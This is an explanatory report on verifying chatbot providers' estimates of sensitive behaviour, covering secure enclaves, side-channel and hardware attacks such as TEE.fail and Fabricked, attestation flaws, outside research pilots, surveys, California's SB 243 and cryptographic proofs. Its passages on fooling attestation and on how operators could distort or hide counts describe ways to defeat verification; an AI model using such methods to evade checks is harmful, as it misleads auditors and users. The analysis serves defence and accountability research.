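An enclave processes whatever it receives. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the key service can't stop somebody from sending invented data through fake devices. The noise protects Marta even if every other upload is fake, but it doesn't stop fake uploads from distorting the count. A campaign group with 150 fake phones could double the number of cases counted in a batch of 100,000.

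The provider could also lower the estimate. By adding 50,000 harmless fake uploads to 100,000 real ones, it could reduce a share of 0.15% to 0.10%. It also runs the software that passes uploads to the enclaves, and the policy doesn't require it to pass on all of them. It can't read the uploads, so it couldn't directly pick out those about suicide, but it could leave out those that arrived at night, for example, if it thought people in distress were more likely to write then.

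Google also plans to let analysts set a minimum number of devices for each published group. Cheu and colleagues warn that this suits only people who trust the operator, because fake devices could fill a group up to the minimum.

A batch may be unrepresentative even if every upload is genuine. Google analyses some transcripts from Pixel owners who have turned on the sharing setting, and an enclave can't correct for how these volunteers differ from other users.

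### What operators can learn from outside the enclave

Lagzdin and Ramage say that their guarantees are "subject to known weaknesses in current-generation TEEs". One weakness is that an operator who can't read an enclave's memory can still see how much memory the program uses and the timing and length of the messages it sends. Such indirect clues are called side channels.

In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026) found that a Google insider could use side channels in this system to get around its differential privacy guarantee. For example, an encrypted subtotal became slightly longer if one person's upload added a new category to it. The insider could learn what that upload contained by surrounding it with planted ones.

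The Google team now adds a random amount of padding to these messages so that their length is differentially private, and has proposed a similar defence for memory use. Bell-Clark and colleagues say that research is still needed on defences for four other side channels, which involve the timing of messages and patterns in programs' memory use.

Language models can also leak text this way. According to *OTRO* (2026), an attack called TDXRay recovered users' prompts from an enclave on Intel hardware while all its memory stayed encrypted. Intel responds in *TDXRay* (2026) that programmers can prevent such attacks by following its guidelines for the software inside the enclave. In *SNPeek* (2026), its response to a toolkit for finding side channels in its enclaves, AMD says the techniques are already known and outside what its enclaves promise to stop, though its newer processors address some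 of them.

These answers leave the problem to whoever writes the program. An outside verifier therefore has to check the source code for leaks through timing or memory use, which is much harder than checking that the program adds noise.

### Attacks on the hardware

Other researchers have attacked the chips themselves. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device attached to a server's memory. SecurityWeek reported that the parts cost under $1,000 and that the attack works on current Intel and AMD enclaves and undermines the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). AMD says it plans no fix because it doesn't claim to protect against physical attacks (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025), and Intel takes the same position (*TEE.fail*, 2025). SecurityWeek also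 reported that the researchers who developed Battering RAM, an earlier attack of this type, confirmed that software updates can't solve the problem.

Excluding physical attacks makes sense for a bank that rents servers in a well-guarded data centre and mainly fears hackers. It is less reassuring when the enclave is supposed to protect users from the company that owns the data centre, which in Recorder's case is Google. Asad and colleagues explain that the design doesn't rely on this company's software being trustworthy, but does rely on the company not tampering with the machines. An engineer at a keyboard shouldn't be able to read Marta's note, but Google could in principle send people to tamper with the machines in its own data centre. That would be far harder to hide from colleagues than a database query, so the enclave still offers real protection.

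Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, a 2026 attack that uses software alone, without requiring physical access, to give a malicious operator full access to an AMD enclave's memory. It can also forge attestation reports, which is especially damaging here because a phone would receive a valid signature and send its data to a machine whose operator could read everything. An outside verifier who checked the same report would find nothing wrong.

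The connection between a phone and an enclave can also be insecure. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes how a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to an encrypted connection. In all seven, an attacker could let a user verify a genuine server while the data went to a compromised one. The affected systems include the one Meta uses for AI features in WhatsApp.

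Even without any of these flaws, users have to trust the chip maker, because a company that controls the signing keys could vouch for enclaves that don't exist. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip maker and the operator are independent and don't collude. This is plausible for AMD and Google, but it can't be true when the same company is both chip maker and operator.

### Larger models on protected GPUs and TPUs

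Google's system ran on ordinary processors, so it used a small model. GPUs, the chips that run most large models, can now work inside enclaves too. The processor and the GPU encrypt the data that passes between them, and the GPU produces its own attestation report.

Analysing chats inside secure enclaves used to be slow and sometimes still is. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested a 30-billion-parameter model at Mozilla in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. With protection on, the model produced about 820 tokens (pieces of words) per second instead of 994, a drop of 17.5%. They report 21.1% because they divide the difference by the lower speed.

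Confidential computing slows newer hardware less. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran a model with 229 billion parameters on Nvidia's B200 chips. Protection slowed the model by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight, but by 30% to 40% when the software was poorly configured. Both researchers work for a company that specialises in confidential computing, and they measured speed without testing security. Still, if a provider can run a model more than 50 times the size of Gemma 3 4B with a slowdown of a few percent, speed is no longer a good reason to accept a weak classifier.

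Google had not made that change to its analytics by June 2026. Tandon said its production system still ran only on ordinary processors, using Gemma 3 4B. Tandon also said that models above 20 billion parameters remained a challenge, and that running on GPUs or Google's own AI chips, TPUs, was future work.

Google already runs its much larger Gemini models on protected TPUs for some phone features. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says the TPUs offer protection comparable to a typical enclave. But Google designs the TPUs, operates the servers, and controls the security chip and key store used for attestation, so the attestation gives little assurance to a user who doesn't trust Google. Google publishes fingerprints of its software, and the security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed the system, but reported limits on how fully it could cover attestation between the front-end servers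 and the models. In November 2025, Google said it planned to let outsiders inspect the attestation evidence in later releases.

Apple has tried to avoid depending on a single company. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple began running its most demanding models on Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centres in 2026. Attestation for any component that could expose user data if compromised has to trace back to at least two independent vendors. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, to make it harder to slip in a compromised machine. Apple says it doesn't rely on enclaves alone to stop side-channel attacks.

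Chatbot providers are also working to keep prompts private. Kerner reported that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, now offers businesses a service meant to stop Cohere from reading their prompts. Cohere plans to publish the software so that auditors can confirm this. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, in which a model answers prompts inside an enclave (Miller, 2026, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*).

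If a chatbot ran entirely this way, its provider would have no readable chats to classify, so it could no longer produce figures like OpenAI's 0.15% with its usual methods. It would need something like Google's analytics system to count sensitive conversations. Google says Private AI Compute features can get usage statistics through that system.

### Chats the provider can already read

Most chatbot providers store conversations in a form they can read. If OpenAI copied a million ChatGPT conversations into an enclave to count those about suicide, it would still have the originals. OpenAI could use the enclave to prove that this analysis released only a noisy total, but Marta would be no better protected from OpenAI than before. Encrypting the chats after the chatbot replied would help only if OpenAI also deleted every readable copy, and attestation can't prove that copies outside the enclave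 were deleted.

An enclave could still protect users from the people who do the counting. The data clean room in *How People Use ChatGPT* relied on a vendor to hold the data and enforce the rules. An enclave could enforce similar rules with hardware, so the vendor's staff couldn't read the chats either. Google Cloud's Confidential Space service lets several organisations analyse combined data without showing it to each other or to Google. Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced in *Verifiable, private AI* that the service now supports Nvidia's H100 GPUs, and that customers can have Intel check the attestation before they release their keys, so they don't depend on Google's own check.

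An outside researcher could also bring their own question and build it, along with the model, into the program before launch. If both were in a part of memory that the chip measures, the fingerprint would cover them, and the signed report would show which question produced the count. Google's system doesn't do this for Recorder. The weak point would be the input, because a provider that can read its logs can also search them for the word "suicide" and remove those chats before they reach the enclave.

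## What outside researchers can measure today

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups choose the questions for studies of private chats, but drew the samples and ran the analysis itself. Researchers without a provider's help use public chats, donated chat histories and surveys, none of which can measure very rare behaviours well. From July 2027, California will make some companies report a number related to suicide, but the law doesn't require anyone to audit it.

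### Who controlled what in Anthropic's pilot

Anthropic worked with three groups it already knew: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. Each group wrote its own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied chats on Claude.ai, while METR studied sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

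The researchers received totals for multiple-choice and numerical questions, and descriptions and sizes of groups of similar answers for open-ended questions, but they never saw any conversations.

| Step | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the research questions | The researchers |
| Wording them for Claude | The researchers, with technical help from Anthropic and a final check by its legal and privacy teams |
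| Drawing the sample | Anthropic |
| Running Claude on the conversations | Anthropic, on its own servers and at its own expense |
| Reviewing the results and withholding some | Anthropic |
| Analysing and publishing the results | The researchers, after a limited review by Anthropic |

According to Anthropic's appendix, the company's staff redacted or removed groups containing 4.3% of the conversations in Stanford's study, 3.9% in Oxford's and 3.0% in METR's. Anthropic says it withheld descriptions of how users got around its safeguards but shared most descriptions of other misuse. It told the researchers what it had withheld and why.

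In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, the Stanford team (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this step differently, writing that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations for breaking its usage policies and that all their statistics exclude these. Either way, the loss makes little difference to a study of how people work. But a behaviour found in 0.15% of conversations could disappear from the data entirely, because the 4.3% withheld is almost 30 times as large.

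Anthropic could review the researchers' write-ups for accuracy, user privacy, its own confidential information, and information that might help people break its rules. It asked them to correct some descriptions of its methods. Otherwise, they were free to publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic. The company also released the exact results it had given them, so anyone can redo their calculations.

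### What the three groups found

Shao and colleagues found that 56% of the tasks people brought to Claude were "consequential" or "high-stakes", meaning that they affected outsiders, were hard to undo or could do serious damage. That figure excludes the 34% of conversations with no actionable task. When those are included, about 37% of conversations involved consequential or high-stakes tasks, so Anthropic's summary that "over half of Claude conversations" did is wrong. Similarly, Claude taught the user something in 67% of the 175,000 conversations where the user seemed to want to learn, or 47% of the whole sample.

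The person led and Claude assisted in 72% of conversations. About half contained some friction, such as a vague request or a wrong answer. Conversations averaged 12.4 turns for high-stakes tasks and 6.5 for trivial ones.

Stanford's results allow one check on Claude's consistency. In the multiple-choice question, Claude rated 12% of tasks as high-stakes, or about 7.9% of all conversations. A separate yes-or-no question, which selected high-stakes conversations for closer description, gave 7.8%. The close match suggests that Claude was consistent, but it could have made the same mistakes both times.

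Oxford's study of how people feel while using Claude came closest to the sensitive behaviours that companies have tried to count. In early results, people tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, and to push back when it refused or disagreed. But Claude rated both the user's feelings and its own behaviour from the same text, so a friendly tone could have raised both ratings.

METR is estimating how much time Claude Code saves by comparing how long each task took with Claude's estimate of how long it would have taken without AI. Early results suggest that newer models save more time. METR also found that Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. But this correlation doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. If Claude always estimated twice the true time, the correlation would be perfect, but the estimated speedup would be double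 the real one.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a similar method on 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff and estimated a speedup of about 1.5 to 13 times. METR could ask those staff what they had been doing, which it can't do with Anthropic's users.

Oxford and METR had not finished their write-ups when Anthropic announced these results in August. None of the results announced so far estimates how many users are suicidal, delusional or emotionally dependent on Claude.

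### Questions that worked on one set of chats and failed on another

Shao and colleagues tested their questions on WildChat, the public collection, because they could read those conversations. For each question, they labelled ten conversations by hand and compared their labels with Claude's. At first, the labels matched 56% of the time. They then rewrote the questions until all the labels matched on the same conversations.

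Perfect agreement is weak evidence here because the team had adjusted the questions to fit those ten conversations. Even zero mistakes on ten new conversations would be compatible with an error rate as high as 26%.

The team next ran its questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations and measured how evenly the answers to each question were spread across the options. A score of 0 meant that every conversation got the same answer, and 1 meant that all answers were equally common. The question about what was at stake scored 0.75. This test can identify a question that always gets the same answer, but random answers would score close to 1.

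Anthropic reports that some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. WildChat has more casual and creative conversations. Anthropic's own researchers usually refine their questions over several weeks of trial runs on Claude data. Outside researchers couldn't do this, because Anthropic would have had to repeat its privacy review each time.

Anthropic withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had made the group descriptions misleading. Reviewers have some chance of noticing a problem like that, but they would be much less likely to notice a question that wrongly counted one conversation in 1,000 as suicidal, because the total would look plausible.

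Shao and colleagues say they couldn't validate Claude's labels on the real conversations, and expect that it misclassified a small number. A few errors would hardly change their 72% figure for human-led conversations, but could outnumber the true cases of a rare behaviour.

The pilot shows that outsiders can choose what to ask about private chats and publish answers the company might not like. That is an improvement on waiting for the company to study the same subject. But nobody outside Anthropic checked that the sample was random or that the counts were right. If the sample had left out chats that users later deleted, the researchers could not have known. The Imperial College audit tested only whether the results exposed users.

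There is no sign that Anthropic distorted anything, and it had little reason to tamper with a count of people asking for legal advice. It would have more reason to tamper with a count of how often Claude encourages delusions.

### Counting mental health conversations in public chats

Researchers can read public chats and choose their own sample, so they don't have to trust a provider. McBain, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to label 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat for their study, *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (*JAMA Network Open*, August 2026).

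The estimate depended heavily on the definition. The model classified 4.90% of conversations as touching on mental health, but only 0.21%, or 1,317 conversations, involved an identifiable real person explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem.

Classification errors could matter just as much. Two people labelled 370 conversations, and a third settled their 22 disagreements. Against these labels, the model had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%. It would wrongly flag about 5% of conversations unrelated to mental health, slightly more than the 4.90% of all conversations it flagged. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which adjusts for these error rates, puts the share of mental health conversations just below zero.

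With so few labelled conversations, the actual false positive rate could easily be lower. The corrected share would be about 1.7% if the rate were 3.5%, and 5.6% if there were no false positives. McBain and colleagues' 95% confidence interval, 4.84% to 4.95%, covers only sampling error.

The error rates may also not apply to the full collection. In the labelled sample, 67% of the model's flags were correct. Together with the sensitivity and specificity, this figure implies that about 10% of the sampled conversations concerned mental health and that the model flagged about 14%. That is nearly three times the share it flagged in the full collection, a difference far too large to be chance if the sample was random and the model applied the same rule to both. The labelled conversations may have been unusual, or the model may have applied a different rule.

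The human labels recorded only whether a conversation was related to mental health. The published error rates therefore don't show how accurate the narrower figure of 0.21% is.

That figure and OpenAI's 0.15% measure different things, though they look close. OpenAI counted weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while McBain and colleagues counted conversations in which users sought help with any psychological problem. The 2.9% of Claude conversations that Anthropic classified as affective isn't comparable with the 4.90% either, because it includes coaching and relationship advice.

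McBain and colleagues recommend that future studies report crises, conversations framed in clinical terms, and broader emotional conversations separately. If providers and outside researchers used the same three definitions, they could at least compare their results, although WildChat's users would still differ from a provider's ordinary users.

### Donated chats and surveys

Users can give researchers conversations they would never publish. Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* describes how a researcher named Moore tested how chatbots responded to invented prompts, then wanted real chat logs to see how problems appeared in people's conversations.

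Donated chat logs can show how a delusion develops over weeks, but not how common delusions are, because people whose chats went badly have more reason to donate. Even if donors were chosen at random, researchers would need about 67,000 of them to measure a prevalence of 0.15% with a relative error of 10%, compared with the 300 in *Bowling with ChatGPT*.

Surveys are easier to make representative. In November 2025, researchers from RAND, a non-profit research organisation, and the hospital group Mass General Brigham surveyed 1,009 people in the US aged 12 to 21. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026) reports that one in five had used chatbots for mental health advice, which would be about 8.6 million young people nationally. An earlier survey, reported in Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots*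 (2025), found that about one in eight had, so use may have grown.

Results vary widely depending on whom researchers ask, when, and what they count as support. The figures below come from *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, except those from the RAND survey.

| People surveyed | Share who had used AI for mental health support or advice |
|---|---|
| 428 US students, early 2024 | 5% |
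| 1,009 people in the US aged 12 to 21, November 2025 | about 20% |
| Two samples of about 1,800 US adults | 24% and 35% |
| 771 Dutch adults with a current or past mental health condition | 38% |
| 393 adults | 47% |
| 499 US adults with a current or past mental health condition | 49% |

These percentages are much higher than OpenAI's because they include, for example, anyone who has ever asked a chatbot for help with stress. They don't contradict the claim that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. At that rate, a survey that asked 1,009 chatbot users about suicidal planning in the past week would find one or two cases on average, and people in crisis may be less likely to answer.

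Surveys can also measure things that a provider's logs usually can't. Becker's Behavioral Health's *1 in 5 youths, young adults seek mental health advice from AI* reports that 63.3% of those in the RAND survey who used chatbots for mental health advice had told nobody about it. A survey can cover people who use several companies' chatbots as well.

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used AI for emotional support. Most were already receiving professional care, and their most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden other people. Those who had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported relying on AI more and seeing more harmful behaviour from it. Everyone in the sample had used AI for support, so the survey can't show how common such use is. For the scale of suicidal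 conversations, the paper cites OpenAI's figure of 0.15%.

The psychiatrist John Torous told JMIR Publications that a lot of the best data on AI and mental health comes directly from AI companies.

### What California will require companies to report

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) regulates companion chatbots. Operators must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline. From 1 July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The office must publish the data on its website.

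The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Apps such as Replika clearly qualify. General chatbots such as ChatGPT may also qualify, though a September 2025 legislative analysis contrasts them with apps marketed as companions.

The number of referrals is a poor guide to how many people are at risk. One person could receive ten referrals in an evening, or none if the system misses a coded message. The report may include only the items listed in the law, which don't include the number of users, so readers can't calculate a rate from it. The law also doesn't specify whether to count referrals to users outside California.

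Companies' counts could differ enormously even if their users were identical. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused every suggestion to seek outside help, up to ten times. Almost all the chatbots recommended help in their first reply, but Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending it at the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always continued until the tenth.

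If each recommendation counted as a referral, the same person would add about one to Anthropic's total and 11 to Google's. The researchers counted any suggestion to contact another person, which is broader than the law's definition. They also tested the models without the instructions and safety systems that consumer apps may add, so the real difference could be smaller.

A company's reported referrals could also drop after a chatbot update, even if just as many users were suicidal. Nepal and colleagues compared older and newer versions of five chatbots, and each newer version stopped making referrals sooner. For two OpenAI models, the average number of refusals before the chatbot stopped fell by about half.

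An earlier version of the bill would have produced more useful information. According to a legislative analysis from July 2025, it would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and to undergo regular audits by an independent third party. Legislators changed the reporting requirement from detections to referrals and dropped the audits. Companies must still use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but they don't have to publish the result or its error rate.

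Anyone injured by a violation can sue, so a court might examine a company's records in a particular case, but this is a much weaker check than a regular audit. The requirement to detect suicidal thoughts also puts users' privacy at risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that companies may need to analyse conversations and keep sensitive information about users' mental health to comply.

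New York's 2025 law on AI companions requires similar crisis referrals, but as enacted it did not require companies to report how many they made.

### Outside assessors with employee-like access

Some outsiders now have far more access to AI companies than the researchers in Anthropic's pilot did, but for a different purpose. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices in October 2026 and gave them company equipment and access to internal tools. The following month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

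These arrangements appear to focus on the risks of the models, not statistics on how people use them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes assessments of its models and safety practices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that such assessors would report incidents, help assess whether models are aligned and check whether companies keep their safety commitments. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that assessors need this access because a model could cause serious harm inside a company before release.

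METR's embedded staff at Anthropic can use internal tools to study model risks, but METR received only totals and group descriptions for its study of Claude Code users.

If companies let embedded assessors check their mental health figures, readers might still see little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

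Anthropic had even more control over an earlier review, because it could have blocked publication (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The company made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during Anthropic's review of their work.

The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. SE Gyges also argues that METR's staff are too close socially to people at AI companies to be independent, and METR has disclosed such ties. These concerns would be serious for a prevalence estimate, because other researchers couldn't repeat METR's count to check it.

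### Calls for companies to show their evidence

The day after OpenAI published its estimates in October 2025, Steven Adler, who once led product safety at the company, argued in a *New York Times* essay that people deserve more than a company's word that it has dealt with safety problems. He noted that OpenAI had given no rates from earlier months for comparison, and asked it to report its mental health figures regularly.

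OpenAI's regular Signals statistics still leave out suicide and psychosis. Anthropic agrees that oversight requires outside researchers to ask their own questions about real usage data, and has invited others to apply for access. But it found the pilot slow and expensive to run, and has not decided how many more studies to support or what kinds.

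## What it would take to prove an estimate to an outsider

Suppose a provider says that 0.15% of its users showed signs of suicidal planning this week. An outside verifier who can't read the chats would have to establish five things:

1. The provider counted all the relevant chats.
2. The chats came from real users.
3. The provider ran the program it described, and any noise it added was random.
4. The program recognises what the provider says it recognises.
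5. The provider published every result, not just the most convenient one.

Cryptography and secure enclaves can prove most of what the provider did with the chats it counted. Proving that no chats are missing also requires users' help, and neither tool can show that a definition of suicidal planning is sensible.

### Missing chats

A provider could lower its estimate by leaving out some of the users who would raise it. A cryptographic commitment makes this harder. The provider hashes each chat together with a random number, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until a single hash, the root, remains. It publishes this 32-byte root. If it later changed or removed a chat, the chats would no longer match the published root. The random numbers stop anyone from checking a guess about what a chat says by hashing the guess and looking for a match.

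If the provider publishes the root before it knows the question, it can't choose which chats to remove to suit that question, unless it guesses the question in advance. Any provider can guess that a regulator will ask about suicide, so it could run its own classifier during the week and leave the flagged chats out of the root.

Receipts would let users detect this. When Marta finishes a chat, the provider sends her phone a signed receipt containing the chat's hash. Once the root is public, her phone requests the other hashes needed to get from her chat to the root. For 30 billion chats, that is about 35 hashes, or roughly a kilobyte. If the provider can't supply them, the receipt is evidence that the provider left out a chat it had accepted, and Marta doesn't have to show anyone what she wrote.

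As an illustration, suppose a provider drops half of the 0.15% of users who are cases. It has then dropped 0.075% of all users. If n randomly chosen users check all their receipts for the week, the chance that at least one finds a chat missing is

1 − (1 − 0.00075)^n,

which reaches 95% at about 4,000 users. On average, three of them would find a chat missing. If the provider dropped only a tenth of the cases, the check would need about 20,000 users.

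The calculation assumes that people in crisis are as likely as anyone else to take part. If they were half as likely, the check would need about 8,000 users. The receipts also have to come from software that the provider doesn't control, because the provider's own app could fail to ask for them. And the provider could say that users had deleted the missing chats, so deletion requests would need a user's signature too.

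A missing receipt can expose someone, because if the provider drops only suicidal users, anyone whose chat is missing is probably suicidal. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) studies the theory of checks whose verdict reveals little about any one person in the sample. An earlier general method needs at most about 1/ε times as many samples as a non-private check, which at ε = 0.1 could mean 40,000 users instead of 4,000. The 2026 paper reduces this increase for one kind of proof by allowing a small δ.

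### Fake chats

A provider can issue receipts to accounts it invented, so receipts don't reveal fake users. As with uploads to an enclave, fakes can push an estimate in either direction, but raising it takes far fewer fakes than lowering it. Doubling a share of 0.15% takes about one fake case for every real case, while halving it takes one harmless fake account for every real user.

An auditor could look for fakes by picking random entries under the root and asking the provider to put it in touch with the account holders. The auditor would learn who they were but not what they wrote. If the provider had lowered a share of 0.15% to 0.10% by adding harmless accounts, a third of the entries would be fake, and eight random entries would include at least one fake 96% of the time. If the provider had instead doubled the share by adding fake cases, only about 0.15% of entries would be fake, and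 the auditor would have to check about 2,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

Counting users rather than messages also limits how much high-volume accounts can distort an estimate, because each account counts only once. The campaign against Claude that peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day used more than 3,500 accounts. It could have distorted an estimate of the share of messages that show a behaviour, but would barely have affected the share of users.

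Signed identity documents could make fake accounts harder to create. *Towards Verifiable Differentially-Private Polling* (2022) describes a poll that uses the age on a person's digitally signed ID card and proves that the noisy result is correct. The verifier has to trust the government that signed the card. A similar system could show that each account belonged to a different person, but the signature wouldn't cover what that person typed, so someone with a valid ID could still invent a suicide plan. Many people would also reasonably refuse to connect an ID to a chatbot they confide in.

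### Running the stated program

Google's enclave system lets outsiders check which programs handled people's data and how they added noise, but not which question the language model answered. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) solves a similar problem for safety tests. An auditor loads the test code and questions into an enclave, and the company loads its model. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with a signed report that includes hashes of the model, code and questions. For a prevalence estimate, the company's chats would replace the test questions, and the signed report would cover the classifier and the wording of its question.

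Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a small Llama model on three benchmarks, using 500 prompts from each. Running the model in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary GPU. (The factor of 21.7 in their introduction compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside an enclave.) They also had to compress the model, which lowered its score on a test of general knowledge from 58.9% to 51.4%. Enclaves that include GPUs had slowdowns of a few percent in recent tests, and they should remove most of the added expense and lost accuracy.

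The verifier still has to trust the company that made the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' enclaves. An attacker would then have to break every enclave to make the results agree on a false count. But this also puts the chats at greater risk, because breaking any one enclave would be enough to steal them.

The chats may also change on their way into the enclave. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, considers an agency that quietly removes parts of an application before a model scores it. He proposes a signed record that includes hashes of both the original document and the version the model read. A similar record would be useful for chats. OpenAI's Signals pipeline, for example, removes personal information and shortens long messages before classifying them, and an auditor would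 want to know that it removed nothing else.

The provider may keep some of its code secret, including the code that chooses which accounts to sample. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes putting an AI auditor in an enclave, where it reads private files and answers an outsider's questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The owner hashes every file beforehand, and the audit stops if one changes. An outside verifier could ask whether the sampling code excludes any accounts, without having to see the code.

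Rowstron tested the auditor on the code behind 21 published computer science papers, and each audit took 20 to 85 minutes. When he paired each codebase with the wrong paper, the auditor always concluded that they didn't match. It was less consistent on three questions that didn't depend on the paper, such as whether the code was of production quality. Of those 63 answers, 18 changed between the two runs. That is 29%, although Rowstron puts it at under 20%. The tests also used an emulated enclave and sent material to Google's Gemini model, so they didn't show that the code would stay private.

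Rowstron limits a session to about 40 questions, whose answers can reveal at most 80 bits of information. That is too little to copy a large program, but a single answer could reveal whether Marta had mentioned suicide. Questions about the chats themselves would therefore need differential privacy as well.

### Checking a random part of the work

Checking a calculation can take less computation if only part of it is repeated. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for customers who can't see a provider's model. As the model runs, the provider sends the customer hashes of intermediate results. The customer later picks parts of the calculation at random, and an enclave repeats only those parts. The provider can't know in advance which parts will be checked, and the enclave never has to hold the whole model.

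An outside verifier could do the same with the classifier's labels. The provider would commit to a yes or no for every chat, and an enclave would then reclassify a random sample. If the prevalence was 0.15% and the provider had changed half of the yeses to noes, about 0.075% of the labels would be wrong, and catching the change with 95% probability would again take about 4,000 checks. Language models can give slightly different results on different machines because of rounding. AFTUNE allows for this with a tolerance, but a borderline chat could still get a yes on one machine and a no on another, so a single mismatch wouldn't prove fraud.

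For rare behaviours, it matters a great deal how much error a spot check tolerates. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proves random parts of the calculation behind a chatbot's reply. With the default settings, the check can accept a reply even if just under half of the computation was wrong. That limit is reasonable for catching a company that secretly uses a cheaper model, since nearly all the computation would be wrong. But a provider could probably turn a classifier's yes into a no by changing much less than half of the computation. Lowering the limit to 10% raises the number of spot checks per reply from 315 to 2,073, and the work of proving grows roughly in proportion.

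Showing a verifier parts of a calculation can also reveal private data. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a 7-billion-parameter model's whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with an older system took 388 seconds. With the faster method, the verifier sees some of the model's weights and internal values. If the input were Marta's chat, the internal values might reveal something about what she wrote.

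### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, write the statement to prove as

C(x, w) = y,

where C is the calculation, x is the public input, w is the secret input and y is the result. For a prevalence estimate, x would include the root of the logs, a commitment to the classifier and its question. The chats would be w, and the published count would be y. Unlike an enclave, this doesn't require anyone to trust a chip maker.

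Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large language models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took 986 seconds to prepare and another 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. In April 2026, Bicakci still thought that proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters required too much computation to be practical.

Two systems released in November 2026 changed this. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a 32-billion-parameter model's work on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a system for proving which model produced a reply. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. According to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*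 (Pogorelec, 2026), FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one GPU and takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

This is too expensive to do for every reply from a popular chatbot, but a prevalence estimate needs only a sample. The table shows roughly what it would take to prove 100,000 labels, one for each chat in a sample the size of OpenAI's monthly sample for Signals.

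| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each chat | 4,096 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Time on one GPU | 107 days | 11 days |
| Total size of the proofs | 14 terabytes | 1.9 terabytes |
| Time for one processor core to check them all | 22 days | 24 days |
| Hides the model's weights | No | Yes |

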